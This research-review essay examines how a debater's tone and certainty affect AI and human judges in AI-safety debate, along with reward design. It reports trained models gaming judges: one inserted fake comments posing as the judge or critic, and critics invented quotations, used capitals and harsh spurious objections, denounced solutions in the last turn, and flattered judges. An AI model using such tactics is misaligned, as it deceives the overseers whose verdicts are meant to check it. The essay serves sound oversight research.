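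The judges were more likely obeying their prompt than showing a boomerang effect. In the prompt, Carro and colleagues told each judge to "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions." After the debate, they told it to consider its earlier belief and ignore its general knowledge, but allowed it to change its answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that these instructions may conflict, and that some results may reflect how a model follows instructions rather than how it revises beliefs.

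The debate could also have made the instructions easier to follow. Each debater had to argue from one of the two general beliefs, so the transcript showed which specific answer went with which belief. A judge that had first picked an answer that didn't fit its assigned belief could then correct it. That would move both groups toward their assigned beliefs even if neither reacted against a speaker.

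GPT-5.2's results without an assigned belief support this reading. In that condition, it started with 30 wrong answers of its own, and debate corrected 13 of them (43 percent). When the prompt assigned a mistaken belief, it started with 165 wrong answers, and debate corrected 6 (4 percent). The wrong answers in the two conditions may differ in difficulty, but the size of the gap suggests that the instruction caused most of it.

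Average confidence among judges with a mistaken belief also fell, from 83 to 80 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 77 to 75 for GPT-5.2, whereas a boomerang effect would have raised it. With a single consultant, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 11 to 21 percent when it had been given a mistaken belief and fell from 92 to 75 percent when it had been given a correct one. It seems to have deferred to the consultant whichever belief it had been given.

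Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-source model, came closest to the predicted pattern. With the strongest method of instilling a mistaken belief, its accuracy fell from 30.7 to 4.1 percent, its confidence rose from 93 to 98, and debate corrected none of its wrong answers. But Qwen also favored whichever argument came first, so its verdicts depended on more than its assigned belief and the content of the arguments.

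### AI judges as stand-ins for people

Even a real boomerang effect in an AI judge would be weak evidence about people, because AI models and people respond to arguments differently. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared the two using ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and mark the replies that changed their view. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, then asked eight AI models to play the original poster and judge each reply.

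The models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, were between 0.08 and 0.18. They agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

Some of the differences concern forcefulness. Replies with more definite wording were slightly more likely to change a person's mind (an odds ratio of 1.07), but such wording made no detectable difference to the models. Replies that relied purely on emotion, which made up only about 1 percent of the total, persuaded people 42 percent of the time and the models 24 percent of the time. These are correlations, and people who post on ChangeMyView have asked to be challenged. Still, the results show no sign that assertive wording repels human readers, and they suggest that an AI judge could miss the effects of tone altogether.

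The role a model is told to play also affects its judgments. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster, all eight became more likely to say that a reply had failed, even though the arguments were identical. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly rejected successful replies in 8 percent of all its judgments as the poster and 38 percent as an observer.

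AI models also sometimes shift away from the option they are pushed toward. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026), models made choices such as whether to save five young people or six old ones, sometimes after a short cue in favor of one option. On this task, 17.7 percent of the statistically significant effects went against the cue, compared with 10.5 percent on a test of social stereotypes and 0.2 percent on a set of everyday dilemmas.

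When a model already had a preference, cues against it backfired in 26 percent of cases and cues in favor of it in 13 percent. This resembles what social judgment theory predicts, but the differences between models don't fit a general rule about persuasion. Without extended reasoning, about three-quarters of the significant shifts in GPT-5.2's choices on two of the tests went against the cue, while DeepSeek's almost never did. GPT-5.2 is also the model whose mistaken judges did so badly in Carro and colleagues' debates, so its results may partly reflect a quirk of the model.

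Giving an AI judge a person's profile doesn't make it judge more like that person. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and pandemic beliefs of their human judges, then had it judge the same debates. It matched the human verdict 66 percent of the time with the profiles and 68 percent without them. It was also more accurate than the people it imitated, at about 78 percent compared with 70. An AI judge of this kind may help find the right answer, but it can't show how a skeptical person would react to a forceful speech.

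### Changing how one side argues

None of these experiments varied a debater's tone or stated certainty while holding the evidence constant, and no other known debate study has done so. Rahman and colleagues' debates were also not very heated. When they had AI models classify the persuasion strategies, conflicting evidence appeared in about two-thirds of the debates, and emotional strategies such as encouraging empathy were rare.

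*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing style directly. The researchers wrote AI debates about detective stories in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches using rhetorical devices such as padding and jargon, and left the other side's unchanged. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used the devices (95 percent confidence interval, 2.9 to 14.2 points). It helped whichever side used it, so it could make a false accusation more persuasive as well as a true one.

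This is evidence against the idea that judges generally punish a debater for trying too hard. But Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the rewritten side and moved none away, which removed the versions most likely to backfire. Some off-putting versions may have survived because humans and AIs react differently enough, but the screening still favored persuasive ones. The human judges also had no earlier opinion about who was guilty. A much better test of the boomerang effect would use heated or overconfident speeches, no screening, and judges who already suspect the wrong person.

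## How strongly a debater should argue

Developers have to choose instructions and rewards for debaters even though no one has tested tone directly in a debate. The existing evidence supports some provisional choices, which differ for each kind of forcefulness.

A debater should state its assigned answer plainly and claim nothing beyond it. If it softens "true" to "possibly true", it gives the judge a reason to doubt the answer. The softer claim would be closer to a skeptical judge's view, but distance alone rarely seems to push people away. The debater's confidence in each point should match the evidence, because an overclaim can hurt its case more than the confident tone helped if an opponent exposes it.

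Debaters should avoid hostility. It adds no information, and the vitriolic paragraphs in Velez and Liu's experiments are the only wording known to have pushed readers away from the position being argued more than once. Debaters should still present their strongest evidence, preferably in the opening statement, since a judge who sees only weak arguments may conclude that the debater has nothing better.

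### One argument in two versions

Here is an invented speech for the honest debater in the antibody debate, first overheated and then revised.

> There is no doubt whatsoever that everyone who recovers from COVID-19 makes antibodies and keeps them for decades. My opponent's Fudan University study is a disgraceful distraction, and only someone who wants to be fooled would fall for it. The science is settled.

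> Most people who recover from COVID-19 make antibodies. In the Fudan University study that my opponent cites, 94 percent of patients had higher antibody levels than uninfected people. Some patients had no detectable antibodies, but the claim is only about most patients. The evidence on how long antibodies last is mixed, but that is a separate question.

"Most" replaces "everyone" because it is the word in the assigned answer, and because one patient without antibodies would disprove the stronger claim. The remark about decades, which the opponent attacked in the real debate, is cut for a similar reason.

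"No doubt whatsoever" and "the science is settled" express the debater's certainty without giving the judge a reason for it. In the revised speech, the debater still states the main claim firmly and expresses doubt only about how long antibodies last.

The line about wanting to be fooled is the riskiest in the first version. It is aimed at the opponent's study, but a judge who found that study convincing will take it personally. It also dismisses a study that supports the debater's own answer, so the revision replaces the insult with the study's main result.

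In the revision, the debater also admits that some patients had no detectable antibodies. The opponent would probably have mentioned them anyway, and raising the point first lets the debater explain why it doesn't change the answer. But the admission uses up words, and a dishonest opponent could quote it out of context.

Debaters may also need to reason privately before they argue. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, ran AI critics without private reasoning to save money. A critic would often list several supposed flaws in a solution, realize that they weren't flaws, and only then find a real one. By then, the false claims had made the judge suspicious of the true one.

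### What the reward favors

Debaters won't keep following instructions about tone if training rewards them for doing otherwise. Kenton and colleagues gave some critics an "Honest Broker" prompt, which told them to confirm correct solutions and criticize only flaws that mattered. Early in training, these critics often conceded that a solution was right. By the end they rarely did, and they nitpicked just as much as critics told to present the strongest case against the solution.

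If the reward comes from real human verdicts, a tone that puts judges off will lose debates, and training should remove it. An AI judge may react differently. Suppose a heated tone lowers a debater's chance of winning by a points with human judges and raises it by b points with an AI judge. If people judge a share s of the training debates, heat changes the average chance of winning by

(1 − s)b − sa

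so training discourages heat only if s is greater than b/(a + b). With a = 5 and b = 2, people would have to judge more than 29 percent of the debates, which would be very expensive. If the AI judge doesn't react to heat at all, b is zero and any human share pushes in the right direction. But with people judging 1 percent of debates, the average penalty is only 0.05 points, and other influences on the reward could easily swamp it.

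Tuning the AI judge on human verdicts helps only if those verdicts show how committed people react to a forceful opponent. Arnesen and colleagues' judge learned partly from the science fiction debates, where nearly all the human judges started close to 50 percent, so it could learn little about that reaction.

Even when the reward is based entirely on human verdicts, training can preserve a tone that repels a minority of judges. Suppose nine judges are 60 percent confident in the debater's answer after a calm speech and 63 percent confident after a heated one. A tenth judge, skeptical from the start, is 10 percent confident after the calm speech and 5 percent after the heated one. If the reward is the judge's confidence, as in Arnesen and colleagues' main experiment, the heated speech earns 0.022 more on average, so training favors it.

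A reward equal to the logarithm of the judge's confidence would reverse this. A fall from 10 percent to 5 would lower the reward as much as a fall from 80 to 40, and the heated speech would receive 0.025 less on average. Arnesen and colleagues trained a debater with a logarithmic reward, and it won 41 percent of its debates against the one trained on plain confidence. That is a fairly small loss, but their judge had no prior opinions about the stories, so the experiment couldn't show whether a logarithmic reward makes debaters more careful with hostile judges.

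### Winning and informing

A tone that wins debates may not help judges find the truth. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, padding, jargon, logical fallacies and repeated appeals to an early piece of information moved verdicts by about 9 percentage points, whichever side used them. The estimates for the individual rhetorical devices ranged from 7 to 11 points, though none was statistically significant by itself.

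Suppose the honest debater wins 70 percent of debates when both sides speak plainly, and that the devices add or subtract 9 points. The table shows how often the honest debater would win, which is also the judge's accuracy.

| | Dishonest debater speaks plainly | Dishonest debater uses the devices |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater speaks plainly | 70% | 61% |
| Honest debater uses the devices | 79% | 70% |

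Each debater does better with the devices, whatever the other does, so training should push both toward them. In the table, this doesn't change accuracy because the two effects cancel. But two padded speeches full of jargon may be harder to follow. If that lowered accuracy in the bottom-right cell to 62 percent, both debaters would still use the devices, because accuracy would fall to 61 percent if the honest debater alone gave them up. Training would then have made the judge less accurate by making both debaters more persuasive.

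Informing a judge may also be harder to learn than attacking an opponent. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues used known answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether or not the solution was correct. The critic improved slowly, even though it could learn to tell good solutions from bad accurately when trained to classify them itself. They suggest that the judge was hard to sway or that its verdicts were too noisy for the critic to learn from.

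### Pitching the argument to the judge

According to social judgment theory, a persuader should find the listener's latitude of acceptance and argue for a position just inside its edge. With the more involved judge in the nine-position example, a debater who did this would be arguing for the wrong answer.

The debater can't change its assigned answer, but it can choose supporting claims to suit the judge's prior belief. For a judge who distrusts vaccines, it might pick a study from a source the judge respects, which is a choice between true statements. It might also understate the evidence to seem reasonable, which misleads the judge about how strong the evidence is. Or it might say that the judge is right to distrust health officials, which is flattery if it has no grounds for saying so.

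One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the debater could give the same speech to a judge with the opposite prior belief. A debater that cites a well-chosen study passes this test, while one that tells skeptics that officials can't be trusted and tells everyone else the opposite fails it.

AI models seem inclined to adjust what they argue to suit their audience. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) began with 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. They treated those answers as the models' beliefs.

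Before each debate, the researchers told the model that its judge was likely to disagree with its view, then let it choose a side. In one case, they told a model that had put duty above retribution that its judge was vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side that fit the judge's description over the one that fit their own view. They did this in consultancy and even in debate, where they would face an opponent.

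Switching sides may not have helped the debaters win. The model that judged the debates had instructions to stay objective and didn't play the person described, and the debaters were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. However, a different AI model, which compared arguments in pairs, rated the ones written against the debaters' beliefs as better, especially in clarity and relevance. Agreeing with a judge who held the described views might have made that judge easier to win over, but Carro and colleagues didn't test that.

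Most debate experiments assign the sides, which prevents this kind of switching. Debaters still have an incentive to flatter the judge, though, and this can affect which supporting claims they choose.

### Whether to hide the judge's beliefs

The simplest protection is to tell debaters nothing about the judge, as in Carro and colleagues' later experiments with human judges. A debater then can't adjust its claims to that judge, but it can still learn what judges tend to think. If most judges in training share a false belief, speeches that appeal to it will score higher on average, and training will favor them even though no debater sees a judge's answers.

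Hiding a judge's beliefs from debaters can make their explanations worse, because they don't know what the judge gets wrong. In one of Carro and colleagues' questions, the honest debater had to defend the claim that the consulting firm McKinsey expects between 2,000 and 5,000 operational quantum computers by 2030. The dishonest debater said that McKinsey expects the first one by then. A judge who believes that no one has ever built a working quantum computer would find 2,000 absurd. An honest debater that knew about this belief could begin by showing that such machines already exist. Otherwise, it might use its 100 words on the forecast and never address the judge's reason for doubt.

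Good teachers adjust their explanations this way without being dishonest. But knowing the judge's beliefs would also help the dishonest debater, and probably help it more, since it could build on the judge's mistake. How much an honest debater gains depends on whether it can correct the mistake faster than its opponent can exploit it. None of these experiments compared debates in which debaters knew the judge's beliefs with debates in which they didn't.

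A reasonable compromise is to hide the judge's identity and prior probability but let the judge ask questions that both debaters can see, like the one about "decades" in the antibody debate. A judge who asked "Don't quantum computers still have to be invented?" would give the honest debater a chance to address that doubt, and the opponent could object if the answer was flattering or false. Tailoring answers to the judge is more dangerous in consultancy because a consultant has no opponent to object.

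### How training has changed debaters

Training debaters to win can improve their arguments without making their certainty more informative. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3 8B, to debate copies of itself, and found signs that this produced stronger and more informative arguments than training a consultant did. But in a sample debate about why a family in a story is traveling, two fully trained copies both used the same overstatement.

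One debater said the story "explicitly stated" a missionary purpose, and quoted a character who hopes to build a community and have many children. The other said it "explicitly stated" a financial motive, and quoted a grandfather who complains that his relatives are waiting to inherit his money. Neither quotation states what the debater claimed. In the next round, each accused the other of a "misinterpretation." This is only one transcript, but both debaters expressed equal certainty about incompatible answers, so the judge could not use their certainty to decide who was right.

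Kenton and colleagues trained a model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. They compared debate with ordinary training, in which the judge sees only a solution. In ordinary training, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. The model learned to write in an authoritative tone and to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained these fake comments.

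Adding a trained critic prevented most of this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent with direct rewards for correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued.

The critics still exploited the judge when they could. In early trials without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. At 150 words, critics began using bold type and emphatic language and occasionally came to dominate, although the solutions remained accurate.

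The debaters' style became worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Critics invented quotations, falsely accused the other side of misreading the problem, and wrote in capital letters. When the other side was given a turn to reply, it also used capitals and bold type and made accusations of its own. Judgments nevertheless improved with the extra turn, and the judge focused more on the mathematics, so the benefit of being able to answer a bluff outweighed the harm from the more aggressive style.

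Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment in which solutions became more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections. The critics condemned solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version, a critic would first agree with the solution, then denounce it in the final turn, when its opponent could no longer reply.

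All of these judges were AI models, and they were swayed by heated language, although social judgment theory might predict a boomerang effect. A debater trained this way could learn a style that persuades its AI judge but puts people off. This matters a great deal if the debater will later argue before a human judge, but less if developers plan to use only the solutions, which improved in both experiments.

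One way to keep a critic from learning to argue too forcefully would be to leave it untrained. Arcadia Alignment simulated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then giving more weight to those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that did best with the judge raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique fixed this, and choosing the most effective critiques did not clearly help further.

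Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary trials, debate with a fixed critic did no better than ordinary training, so they consider it essential to train both sides together. The difference may come from how strongly each team optimized. Arcadia Alignment chose among a few dozen samples on 28 problems, while Kenton and colleagues trained the model over many rounds, which gave it time to find whatever the fixed critic missed. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a trained critic may become useful only under stronger optimization.

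### Rules on style

A style rule has to affect the reward or the text that the judge sees, because training can override a prompt. Kenton and colleagues' word limit worked through the reward. If r is the share of the judge's votes for the solution, w is the critique's length and L is the limit, the critic's reward is roughly

(1 − r) − c × max(0, w − L)

where c sets the penalty for each extra word. Developers could penalize insults or unsupported claims of certainty in the same way. They could also remove bold type and capitals before the judge reads a speech, which would take away any advantage from them.

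Every such rule has drawbacks. A critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a real loss. A penalty for insults requires a way to detect them, and a debater could learn to express contempt in ways the detector misses. Penalizing certainty is even harder, because certainty is a fault only when the evidence doesn't justify it. Developers could check this on questions with known answers by having debaters attach probabilities to their claims and scoring those probabilities with the logarithmic rule that Michael and colleagues used for judges.

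Another option is to stop requiring the critic to disagree. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let the critic decide whether the solution was right and then argue for or against it. This helped AI judges reject wrong solutions in most of the model pairings tested, without making them reject more correct ones. One commenter objected that a critic free to agree is closer to an assistant grader than to an opponent, so the results are weak evidence about debaters with a reason to mislead. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format isn't adversarial, and they haven't yet trained models with it.

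Their judges also relied heavily on the critic, even though the prompt told them to check the solution themselves. In one pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases in a class that it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the gap. But a judge that relies on the critic this much would be easy to mislead if the critic had an incentive to do so.

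### Helping the judge

Judges can report probabilities as well as verdicts. Developers could compare a judge's probabilities before and after a debate and look for debating styles that regularly leave mistaken judges surer of the wrong answer. They could then test those styles against milder versions, since the opponent's case might also have contributed to the shift.

Developers can also use judges' reported confidence to decide which verdicts to trust. In Carro and colleagues' human experiments, the most confident verdicts were right more often than the rest, but keeping only those with a confidence of 85 or more would leave about 28 percent of all verdicts. Selecting verdicts this way during training could also teach debaters to make judges confident, which would make confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

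AI judges need more adjustment before their confidence is informative. When Arnesen and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo for a probability, its answers were overconfident, and it sided with a consultant 72 percent of the time even though consultants were right only half the time. Tuning it on human verdicts made it more accurate and better calibrated. They got the best results by reading the probabilities the model assigned internally to each debater's name instead of asking it to state a number.

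Liu and colleagues mention checklists, explicit decision criteria and training as proposed remedies for biased human judgment. A debate judge might use a checklist to consider what evidence supports each answer, whether the quotations show what the debater claims, and whether the verdict would be the same if both speeches were in plain language. Liu and colleagues didn't test such a list, and it would slow judges down, but it is easy to add to an experiment.

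Several judges can correct one another's mistakes if they don't all make the same ones. If each is right 60 percent of the time and they err independently, a majority vote of three is right 65 percent of the time and a majority vote of seven is right 71 percent of the time. If all seven fall for the same trick, the majority is no better than one judge.

Debate training makes weaknesses that judges share especially dangerous, because a debater has an incentive to find them. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues say modern AI systems are very hard to supervise because of their pace, scale and opacity. In a separate paper that Carro and colleagues discuss, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

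Carro and colleagues' results give this some support. Confidence-weighted voting brought groups of human judges to 65 percent accuracy, while expanding AI panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference. Discussion helped AI panels of seven when the judges were different models with different personas, but not when all seven were copies of one model. Developers who add judges should therefore choose ones with different backgrounds and prior beliefs, including some who are likely to dislike a forceful debater.
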